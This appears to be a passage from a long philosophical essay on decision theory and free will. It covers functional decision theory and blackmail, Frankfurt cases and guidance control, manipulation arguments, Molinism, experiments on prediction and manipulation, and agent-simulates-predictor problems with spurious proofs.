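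Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes refusal look worse by reducing the demand to a single payment of $1, which would save the victim from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never be in this situation again. An FDT agent would refuse if the blackmailer were reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that means he threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He answers the argument that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed by saying that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for the victim, who has already been threatened.

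Schwarz also finds it odd that most of the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from scenarios in which no threat arrives, so the victim has nothing to refuse. FDT is then evaluating the consequences of being disposed to refuse, and he thinks its defenders should say so instead of claiming to describe what would happen if the victim refused.

An agent's disposition can affect whether it receives bad news without affecting whether the news is true. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if there are no termites and she would respond by paying him $1,000, or if there are termites and she wouldn't pay. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But the chance of termites is the same whatever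 her policy. If that chance is *p*, a homeowner who would pay loses an extra $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. An FDT agent refuses because its policy determines only in which case the letter comes, whereas in the blackmail case its policy largely determines whether anyone threatens it.

### Whether doing well on average is the right test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more of what they want, and that a theory of rational choice should be judged by this. Schwarz replies that whether FDT agents do better depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Among people who can see whether the box holds a million or nothing, those who take both boxes do better in either case. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts the threats they avoid and the full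 boxes they find.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer would count these effects when designing an agent. But the best design depends on the world the agent will live in, and someone might offer good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents. MacAskill says that he wouldn't want his child to follow FDT in a world where people burned its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such cases unfair because agents are punished for how they decide rather than for what they do, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz sees no way to define it that would favour FDT without assuming FDT's view of what an outcome depends on.

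Demski states the test more exactly, arguing that FDT should choose the policy with the highest expected value under the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and concludes that the bet was foolish. He also argues that a description of a decision problem should explain how agents come to face it. For Bomb, it should include the fact that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there.

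MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Judged by his earlier beliefs, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answers that the test applies to policies, and the best policy, even by those earlier beliefs, is to taste both and choose the one that tastes better. Learning and planning conflict only when someone has predicted how the agent will respond to what it learns, because that response then affects what the agent is likely to see.

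The answer works for sandwiches, but the gambling analogy is weaker because the agent reading the note can still take Right, while a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make. The agent is more like a gambler who can walk away without paying. Demski's side can reply that a predictor able to foresee the gambler walking away would never have offered the bet.

Schwarz proposes a different test that compares how well theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, but he admits that he can't prove it is the right one. It gives full weight to situations that FDT agents almost never meet, while Demski's test gives almost none to how an agent does once it is in such a situation.

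One of FDT's defenders tries to avoid this standoff by suggesting that the person receiving the threat may be hypothetical. On this view, someone who pays is almost certainly real, while someone who refuses is probably a possibility that the blackmailer considered and rejected. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer merely knows his habits, but weaker if she runs detailed simulations, since he might be one of them.

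### What the agent controls after reading the note

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a forum post defending FDT, relies on the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. But if an agent reads the note and takes Left, the predictor has mistakenly predicted Right, so the dependence that usually gives the agent's policy influence over the boxes has failed in this case. The agent still has causal control over whether it burns, but it cannot remove the bomb.

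Before deciding, the agent can't be sure that this is such a case. If it began by thinking it equally likely to take either box, then after reading the note it should be almost certain that it will take Right, because almost everyone who gets this note does. FDT's defenders can therefore say that the predictor was still forecasting the agent's response to the note, and that Left would have been a better response for the predictor to find. They see the agent as still the leader, even though the predictor moved first. CDT's defenders hold that the agent has to take the bomb as given.

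MacAskill tries to accommodate both views by asking separately which act is right and what sort of person to be. In chess, a player wins by checkmating the opponent, but chooses good moves by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. A person might then do best to become someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is an irrational act. Demski objects that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should lead to the best acts. He adds that CDT agents would often choose to follow FDT in future problems, whereas FDT agents would keep following FDT.

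MacAskill's distinction is coherent, but an agent still can't get the benefits of the policy unless it would perform the act. If an agent plans to take Left but would change its mind on seeing the bomb, a good predictor will predict that it takes Right. The policy affects the prediction only because the agent would carry it out afterwards.

This is a reason to want the policy, but it doesn't settle how much an agent should disregard when choosing one. Barnett's thesis in mathematics and philosophy, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a form of CDT that chooses policies and ignores certain observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but considers it a virtue when an agent needs to give others reliable assurances, a need that the last person in the universe doesn't have.

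In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, even though he already exists and would have a better life without them. A commenter replied that if every ancestor reasoned this way with certainty, the story would need an endless line of miserable fathers. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's reasoning to be only probable. Among people who exist, FDT agents do worse in this example, so they do better only if one also counts the people who would never have been born.

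Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design agents that resist blackmail is to change what they care about. A proud CDT agent that would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. By its own standards, it loses nothing by refusing. The July 2026 post similarly treats FDT as loyalty to what one's past self would have committed to, not as a theory of which acts are rational. Its author prefers other defences of FDT but thinks critics should find this one easier to accept, because it lets them keep calling the choice of Left irrational.

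Pride is a common motive, but few people would burn to death out of loyalty to an earlier plan. According to the post, whether anyone could is an empirical question. The predictor's forecast depends on the answer, because someone who sincerely resolved to take Left but would lose their nerve on seeing a bomb there would almost always find one.

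## A maker or bystander who foresees every choice

The predictor in Bomb acts on every forecast she makes. A predictor who wants one particular choice can often just watch someone likely to make it and step in only if they are about to choose differently. A maker can go further and create only an agent who will do what the maker wants. In either case the agent may never learn of the forecast, and it is unclear whether the choice is still the agent's own.

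### Frankfurt's bystander

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through moral responsibility. People often excuse themselves by saying "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects such excuses to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argued that this principle is false.

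Frankfurt first imagines that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose Jones would have given in to the threat, yet acts on his original decision. Frankfurt thinks he is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and suffer the penalty, so Frankfurt replaces the threat with a hidden bystander.

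In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal himself. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else. He would then use hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him decide on the act. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he acted exactly as he would have if Black had not been there, and Frankfurt concludes that he is fully responsible. Frankfurt mentions that Nozick had already used a similar example in lectures.

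By the definition of causal control used so far, Black, not Jones, controls what Jones does. If Jones had been inclined to do something else, Black would have stepped in and made him do the same thing anyway. If Black had wanted a different act, he would have made Jones perform it. Black has this control without doing anything, and it seems to take nothing away from Jones's responsibility. Responsibility must therefore depend on something other than whether a change in the agent would have changed the outcome.

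Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on why the person acted. He proposes that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Jones acted because he wanted to, and Black's presence does not help explain his decision. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer accepted that a person can be responsible without having control, but pointed out that this does not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism, on which the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Determinism might undermine responsibility in some way other than by removing alternatives.

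### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed an account of what Jones retains. In their 1998 book they distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which does not. Their example is a learner driving a car with two sets of controls. She turns right, and her instructor leaves his controls alone because he also wants to go right. If she had turned left, he would have overruled her. She therefore has guidance control over the car's going right, but not regulative control.

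Guidance control requires that the mechanism behind an act respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza test for this by keeping the mechanism the same and imagining different reasons. Suppose that Black wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate and would intervene if necessary, but Jones votes for her after thinking about her policies. The mechanism is Jones's ordinary deliberation, so the test leaves out Black's intervention, which would replace that deliberation. The question is whether Jones, if he had learned that the candidate took bribes, would have seen this as a reason to vote for someone else and could have acted on it.

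Fischer and Ravizza require more of a mechanism's ability to recognise reasons than of its ability to act on them. It must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. They argue that a mechanism that can act on one such reason can act on any, and that people who see what they should do and fail to do it are still responsible.

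The philosopher Alfred Mele objects with the case of a man so afraid of going outside that he would not leave home for his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house were on fire. The man recognises good reasons to go out and would act on one of them, so he passes the test. Yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. A test that requires only one possible response is probably too weak.

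The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. They come to see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and base this view of themselves on evidence. Someone whose desires a hypnotist implanted overnight has not taken responsibility for the new mechanism, even if it responds to reasons. When a maker designs the agent, ownership of the mechanism matters more than whether it responds to reasons.

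### Whether the warning sign assumes determinism

Black needs to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one act and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane and David Widerker objected that the example then faces a dilemma. If the sign, or the state that causes it, guarantees the decision, the decision is determined, and incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out responsibility, will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide differently after the sign appears, so he has an alternative.

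Frankfurt anticipated part of this. He says that any plausible account of a decision allows it to have causally linked earlier and later phases, and that nothing need have determined the earliest phase. An incompatibilist can reply that this moves the free choice earlier. If Jones had no control over the earliest phase and it fixed what followed, he was not responsible for the result. If he did control it, he could have prevented it, so he had an alternative at that point.

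The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this second answer the "flicker of freedom" response. Jones could have failed to give the sign that kept Black away. The usual reply is that this alternative is too slight to explain his responsibility. If the sign is a twitch, Jones doesn't choose it or know that anything depends on it. The philosopher Carl Ginet made Jones's responsibility depend on whether he could have prevented the sign. Loutensock objects in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases* that this requirement assumes the principle under dispute. The objection is fair against someone who uses the requirement to argue for the principle, but Ginet needs only to show that Frankfurt's story has left Jones an alternative.

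Later examples are meant to avoid the dilemma. Mele and David Robb describe a man in whose brain Black has secretly started a process that will make him decide to steal a car at noon, unless he decides at noon to steal it on his own. He decides on his own, and nothing determined that he would. Black doesn't need to foresee the decision or see any sign of it beforehand. Critics doubt that the story is coherent, because at noon the process must be able to stop every other decision without influencing the one the man makes.

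In the philosopher Derk Pereboom's version, the sign must come before a different choice but doesn't guarantee one. Joe is thinking about cheating on his taxes. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them more attention than he has so far. That attention wouldn't settle his choice, but a neuroscientist's device would detect it and make him cheat. Joe never gives morality that much attention, so the device stays idle and he cheats freely, with nothing determining his decision. But he could have given it more attention, and some critics think we blame him precisely for not doing so.

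Black would have interfered earlier if Jones had been going to choose differently. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin argues that this does not show that Jones, whom Black left alone, was unable to choose differently. She compares the inference to the fatalist's argument that nobody can do anything other than what God foresees. The dispute is therefore partly about what "could" means.

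The dilemma is a weaker objection if we ask only how much Jones's responsibility depends on his chance of choosing differently. Suppose that the twitch predicts his choice correctly 99% of the time, so that he has a 1% chance of choosing differently after Black has decided not to interfere. Few people would say that Jones's responsibility depends on this 1%, or that he would lose all responsibility if the chance fell to zero. An incompatibilist can still insist that zero is special, because it means that something outside Jones settled what he would do. But this objection is about the source of his decision, not whether he had alternatives.

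### A maker who plans one act decades ahead

In Mele's zygote argument, Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out what any zygote (fertilised egg) would grow into. She assembles one in a woman called Mary, choosing its atoms so that it will become Ernie, whose act 30 years later will bring about the event. Diana never interferes after that. Ernie grows up normally, thinks rationally, has excellent self-control, and judges after careful thought that the act is the best thing to do.

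The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ernie is not free or morally responsible, because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. Nothing about how Ernie's zygote came to exist makes him differ, in freedom or responsibility, from a person who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

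Pereboom's argument reaches a similar conclusion in smaller steps. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. He reasons coherently, endorses the desire he acts on, and would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough.

In Case 1, neuroscientists use a radio device to produce Plum's selfish reasoning as he deliberates. In Case 2, they programme him at the start of his life so that he usually reasons selfishly. In Case 3, his family and community train him to reason this way when he is too young to resist. In Case 4, he grows up normally in a deterministic universe, where his genes and upbringing lead him to reason selfishly. The argument is:

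1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 affects his responsibility, and the same is true of Cases 2 and 3, and of Cases 3 and 4.
3. Therefore, Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. Everyone in a deterministic universe is in the same position as Plum in Case 4, so nobody there is responsible.

Diana uses a forecast much as the tester uses simulations to release only well-behaved agents, but she has more choice. The tester must take the agent's response function as given, while Diana chooses Ernie's when she chooses the zygote. She also knows everything Ernie will encounter.

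In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd takes Diana's lack of worry as a sign that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise. If she had really given him free will, she ought to fear that he won't use it as she would like. Todd thinks it is more obvious that Ernie lacks this freedom than that he isn't responsible. But confidence alone can't show that someone isn't free. A husband who is sure that his wife will take her umbrella isn't worried either, and she is no less free because he knows her well. Diana's confidence is different because it rests on a complete deduction from the past and the laws of nature. Todd's conclusion therefore follows only if being able to do otherwise requires that the same past and laws could lead to a different act.

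A defender of guidance control can agree that Ernie could not have done otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, this doesn't excuse Ernie. Todd says his argument makes it more important for compatibilists to reject the principle of alternative possibilities.

### Replies to the manipulation arguments

Some compatibilists hold that the manipulated agent is responsible. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer replaces the goddess Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way. He also considers versions in which the couple have very specific plans for what their child will do 30 years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. If Ernie would be responsible without their plans, he is responsible with them, and the same is true if Diana takes the couple's place.

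Michael McKenna answers Pereboom similarly, starting from Case 4. If a normal person in a deterministic universe might be responsible, and no difference between neighbouring cases affects responsibility, then Plum might be responsible even in Case 1. The reasoning works in both directions, so the conclusion depends on whether one is surer about Case 1 or Case 4. Pereboom replies that people who are undecided about determinism should be guided by the clearer case, and he considers Case 1 much clearer. But a committed compatibilist is not undecided, and can accept the uncomfortable conclusion about Case 1.

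Other compatibilists accept that the manipulated agent isn't responsible but say that manipulation differs from ordinary causation. This is convincing for Case 1, where neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning as it happens and he has never taken responsibility for the mechanism they operate. It is much harder to defend for Ernie, who grew up like anyone else. One suggestion is that his case differs from ordinary causation because Diana set out to bring about this particular act and succeeded. Schlosser also rejects the second premise in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, based on a closer look at what Diana does.

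The difficulty with this reply is that the same atoms might have come together by chance, giving Ernie the same character, thoughts and reasons for his act. If he is responsible in one history and not in the other, his responsibility depends on what somebody wanted before he existed, even though he thinks and does the same things in both.

Mickelson argues that the original zygote argument is invalid, because even if Ernie isn't free, determinism may not be the reason. Ernie may lack free will because he had no say in his own make-up. People in an indeterministic universe have no say in theirs either, so the story might show that nobody could be free under any laws of nature.

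The hard-line reply fits Ernie better. He has guidance control by Fischer and Ravizza's test, since his mechanism responds to reasons and he took responsibility for it as he grew up. Diana also has causal control over his act, because she would have made a different zygote if she had wanted a different event. Her control doesn't reduce his, so blaming her doesn't require excusing him. This doesn't resolve the incompatibilist's doubt about determinism, but it does suggest that part of the unease about Ernie comes from noticing that Diana is also to blame.

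### A creator who knows what everyone would do

Theologians faced a version of Diana's case long before Mele. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, published his solution in 1588. He wanted to reconcile God's complete control over history with people's freedom to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, which determinism would rule out.

Molina held that God knows three things before the world exists, where "before" refers to the order of explanation because God is outside time. God knows everything that could happen. God also knows what each possible person would freely do in any circumstances God might place them in, which Molina called "middle knowledge". God then decides which people and circumstances to create, and so knows everything that will happen. For example, God knew that Peter would freely deny knowing Jesus if bystanders questioned him in the high priest's courtyard. By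 allowing those circumstances to arise, God ensured the denial without causing it.

William Hasker, a philosopher of religion, replies that this God is a master manipulator who knows which button to press to get each result. Unlike a puppeteer, this God controls people by selection rather than force, but still picks every movement in advance. A predictor that picks among true announcements has the same kind of power over a conformer, but far fewer options.

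Molinists answer that the truths about what people would freely do come before God's decision, so God has to work with them and doesn't choose them. Thomas Flint, a modern Molinist, stresses that God therefore can't bring about some possible worlds. If Peter would freely deny Jesus in the courtyard, God can't create a world in which Peter is in exactly that situation and freely stands firm. Alvin Plantinga suggested that perhaps every person God could have created would have done at least one wrong thing in any world where they were free, which would explain why a good God didn't create free people who never sin.

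In the terms used for Newcomb's problem, the Molinist says Peter fixes his response function and God picks what Peter sees. Diana picks both, which is a real difference but perhaps not a large one. Suppose there are ten sets of circumstances in which Peter could either stand firm or deny Jesus. He then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible response functions, and only one has him denying Jesus in all ten. With any of the others, a God who wants Peter to stand firm can find circumstances in which he will. God can also create someone other than Peter. Free choices limit God much more if a plan requires many people to choose well in circumstances that depend on one another.

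The Molinist answer also requires Peter to be the source of the truths about what he would freely do. Robert Adams asked what could make such a truth true when the circumstances never arise. The person never makes the choice, their character doesn't determine it, and if God's will settled it, God would be in control again. Molinists reply that many people accept truths about future free choices, though nothing in the present makes those true either. But a truth about what someone will choose tomorrow can at least depend on the choice they then make. If nothing about Peter explains his response function, then he isn't its source, even if Molina is right that God doesn't control it.

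### Experiments on prediction and steering

Much of this debate rests on intuitions about cases, and experimenters have tested the intuitions of people without philosophical training. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It’s OK if ‘my brain made me do it’*, ran three experiments with stories about perfect prediction of decisions. Most people still attributed free will and responsibility to the person in the story, unless the predictors could also manipulate her. Their answers were similar whether the predictions came from brain scans or from mind-readers.

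Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report detailed figures on responses to a story of this kind. Jill wears a lightweight brain scanner for a month, and neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it, including her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. In one version, they can't influence her. In another, they can also alter her decisions without her knowledge, and they alter one of her votes but not the other. The researchers analysed answers from 122 students for the first version and 166 participants for the second.

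| What the neuroscientists do | Jill's free will | Jill's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Predict her vote and cannot alter it | 91% affirm | 90.2% affirm |
| Could alter her vote but leave it alone | 74.3% affirm | 83.2% affirm |
| Alter her vote | 80.2% deny | 74.3% deny |

The middle row is close to Frankfurt's case, since the neuroscientists have a power over Jill's vote that they don't use. Most people agreed with Frankfurt that she was responsible, but the unused power made her seem somewhat less free. Prediction alone cannot explain this, because the neuroscientists predict her vote perfectly in the first row too.

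Nahmias and Thompson think people deny free will when they believe something has "bypassed" a person's reasons, so that her beliefs and desires make no difference to what she does. When the neuroscientists merely predicted Jill's decisions, 21.4% of the students thought her reasons had no effect. In the other version, 59.4% said her reasons played no part in the altered decisions.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that people had accepted that the predictions were perfect. They gave the 2014 stories to a new online sample and analysed 102 responses. The original result held up, with 94% saying that Jill chose freely when scientists only predicted her vote and everyone denying it when they manipulated her. But 69% of those who thought the predicted vote was free also said that she could have voted for someone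 else after the brain activity that predicted her vote. Three questions tested for this kind of misreading, and 60% gave the mistaken answer to all three.

The misreading was less common in a simpler story in which Jill presses a button with her left or right hand. Rose and colleagues analysed answers from 119 people. Of those who read about prediction, 97% thought Jill chose freely. Among these, 24% said she could have used her other hand after the brain activity. Asked about the moment she became aware of her decision, 51% said she could still have used the other hand, 62% said she could have changed her mind, and 49% said both. So about 36% said neither and still called her choice free.

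The wording of these questions probably doesn't explain all the misreadings. In another experiment with 68 people, Rose and colleagues asked about someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill. Those who had read about prediction rated the statement that this person could still decide to use the other hand, giving it an average of 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many people who say that prediction doesn't threaten free will therefore seem to imagine a prediction that could have failed. The 2014 experiments are good evidence that people don't mind very reliable forecasts, but weaker evidence that they would accept an infallible one.

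Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, looked for the feature of manipulation that makes people excuse its victims. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 American online participants and the same six basic stories. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up, knocks over a table and kills a man. Versions of the story differ in what the tourist and the businessman each foresee and intend. Participants rated both people from 1 to 7 for causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into one score.

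Whether the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do made no significant difference to the businessman's score. The score fell when the tourist intended to influence him, and fell furthest when a drug in the coffee gave him the desire to kill. These are the average scores across the six stories when the second person intends the death:

| What changes about the first person | Second person's score before the change | After |
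|---|---|---|
| Intends the second person's act instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Causes the act by bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The first two drops should be interpreted cautiously. The "after" version in the second row is the same as the "before" version in the third, yet one group gave it 4.87 and another gave it 5.42. That gap is about as large as the effect of intending the death, while the effect of bypassing is more than three times as large. Influence also doesn't fully explain the results. In one experiment, the tourist's score fell from 5.43 to 4.95 when the businessman intended the death, although the businessman can't have influenced the tourist. People seem to divide some of the blame among everyone who intended part of what happened. The first person affected the second person's score significantly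 more than the second affected the first's only in the two experiments that involved bypassing.

Murray and Lombrozo conclude that the premises of manipulation arguments can't both hold, at least if ordinary intuitions decide the matter. People excuse the manipulated agent only when someone bypasses his reasoning, and determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. They also report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013 and found that judgements of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. Pereboom can answer that people's different reactions to two cases aren't a good reason to treat the cases differently.

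An agent's history may matter to people as well. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) reports three experiments in which a substantial number of participants did not hold agents responsible if manipulation had shaped them. In one comparison, 58% denied that a manipulated woman was responsible, while about a third still held her responsible. When nobody had manipulated her, 2.9% denied that she was responsible.

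On this evidence, people object much more to steering than to prediction, and most of all to steering that replaces a person's own reasoning. Diana's case falls between the cases the experimenters tested. She steers Ernie's act as surely as the drug steers the businessman's, but she does so by giving him the reasoning that leads to it, so there was never an earlier Ernie whose reasons she could bypass.

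## An agent that can simulate its predictor

Diana and the Molinists' God know far more than the people whose choices they foresee. But an agent with more computing power than its predictor can work out the forecast before choosing, and this can leave the agent worse off. Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) presents such a case, called "agent simulates predictor". Slepnev credits it to Gary Drescher, who says he distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

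The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. Like the closely related FDT, it compares policies by supposing that the agent's own algorithm outputs them. A UDT agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but here it takes both:

1. The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent. It knows which decision theory the agent uses and that the agent can simulate it, and it reasons from those two facts.
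2. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
3. The agent now treats the contents as settled, whatever it does. Both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee step 3 without running the agent's program, because the agent takes both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty.

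The agent leaves with $1,000. If it had been too weak to run the predictor's program, it would have taken one box, and the predictor would have foreseen that and put $1 million in it. One commenter thinks that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, would fail even the ordinary Newcomb's problem in this way.

The result is surprising because an FDT agent usually gets the million even when the boxes are transparent. But a simulation is harder to disregard than an observation, because an observation is an input to the agent's decision procedure, while the result of a simulation is part of the reasoning the agent uses to compare policies. To treat the two alike, the agent would have to disregard some of its own conclusions as well as its observations.

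### What the agent can prove

The problem can be stated exactly if both parties act on mathematical proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that one of its policies would lead to it, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

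Suppose the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the predictor uses ZFC, a set theory strong enough for most of mathematics. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. But the predictor has time only for short proofs. The agent can search for much longer ones, so it can trace every step of the predictor's search and prove what is in the box.

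| | Provable if the box is full | Provable if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes one box | It gets $1,000,000 | It gets $0 |
| If the agent takes both | It gets $1,001,000 | It gets $1,000 |

The agent first looks for a way to get $1,001,000. If the box is full, it finds a proof that taking both boxes yields this amount. If the box is empty, it finds no proof for $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and then finds that taking both boxes yields $1,000. So the agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

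The agent has now proved that it would get nothing by taking one box, and it can't prove that it would get a million. The predictor is accurate, so one would expect the opposite. But PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't prove that the predictor hasn't derived a falsehood. One could argue that an agent with no proof of the predictor's accuracy is right to take both boxes. It is still worrying that the agent can prove only one of the two claims, since both are true simply because the agent doesn't take one box.

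The result changes if the two systems are swapped, so that the agent uses ZFC with a limited search and the predictor uses PA with a much longer one. The agent can no longer work out the forecast, but it can prove that the forecast will match its choice, and therefore that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that any choice yields more, so it takes one box and gets the million. Knowing that the forecast will match its choice helps this agent more than knowing the forecast would.

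The two parties can't both have this kind of trust. If each of their formal systems could prove the other consistent, both systems would be inconsistent, as a commenter on Slepnev's post points out.

Giving both parties more computing power doesn't help. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives them halting oracles, imaginary devices that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. The predictor has one of these, and the agent has a stronger oracle that can also tell whether programs that use the first kind will stop. The agent still takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The agent again gets the million when it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the stronger oracle.

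### Spurious proofs

Agents that act on proofs can fail even when nobody predicts them. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take either $5 or $10. Their agent searches for a proof of what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The right choice is obviously the $10, but the agent would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent would get $5. The second half would be true because the agent would not take the $10, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the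 logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Such a proof is called spurious. It contains no mistake, but the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing only because the proof stops it from taking the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein's rule avoids this by starting from the best outcome. Suppose PA could prove that the agent won't adopt some policy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so PA could also prove that adopting the policy would lead to the best outcome. The agent might then adopt a policy it had proved it wouldn't adopt. If PA is consistent, this can't happen, so the agent never finds a proof that rules out one of its options.

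The protection applies only when the program reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider another program that can output High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs Low. PA can prove that the program never outputs Medium, and therefore also that outputting Medium would earn 3, so the search may recommend Medium as the program's best option. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what would have happened.

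The agent that simulates its predictor has a related problem. It correctly proves that the box is empty, but the box is empty only because the agent was going to take both boxes. The agent still assumes the box is empty when it evaluates taking only one, although the predictor would have filled the box if the agent's algorithm had taken one.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game in which the more powerful player loses to a person who does almost no calculation. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and writes 9.

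The agent foresees that the human will write 9. It would get nothing by writing 0 or by writing 2 or more, which would push the total above 10. It therefore writes 1 and receives $1, while the human receives $9. For any number *h* up to 9 that the human writes, the agent's best reply is 10 − *h*, so the human gets the most by writing 9. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it did, so it would have no reason to choose 0 over any other number.

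Soares and Fallenstein attribute the game to Slepnev. In the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one answerer couldn't find it in Slepnev's post and believes he was the first to think of it. He also thinks Drescher's problem captures part of what happens in real bargaining.

The human is the leader in this game, because the agent takes the human's number as given and adjusts its own. The agent follows because it can predict the human. A player who couldn't foresee the 9 might write 5, and the human, knowing this, could do no better than write 5 too. Writing 9 is risky, though, because if the other player reasons the same way, both write 9 and get nothing, as in the game of Chicken when neither driver swerves.

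Drescher's agent similarly makes the predictor the leader by computing the forecast first. The forecast still depends on the agent's algorithm, since the predictor would have filled the box if it could see that the algorithm would take only one box. But an agent that takes the forecast as given when comparing its options can't use this dependence. Running the simulation does no harm by itself. If the agent ran it, ignored the result and took one box, a predictor who could foresee this would still put in the million.

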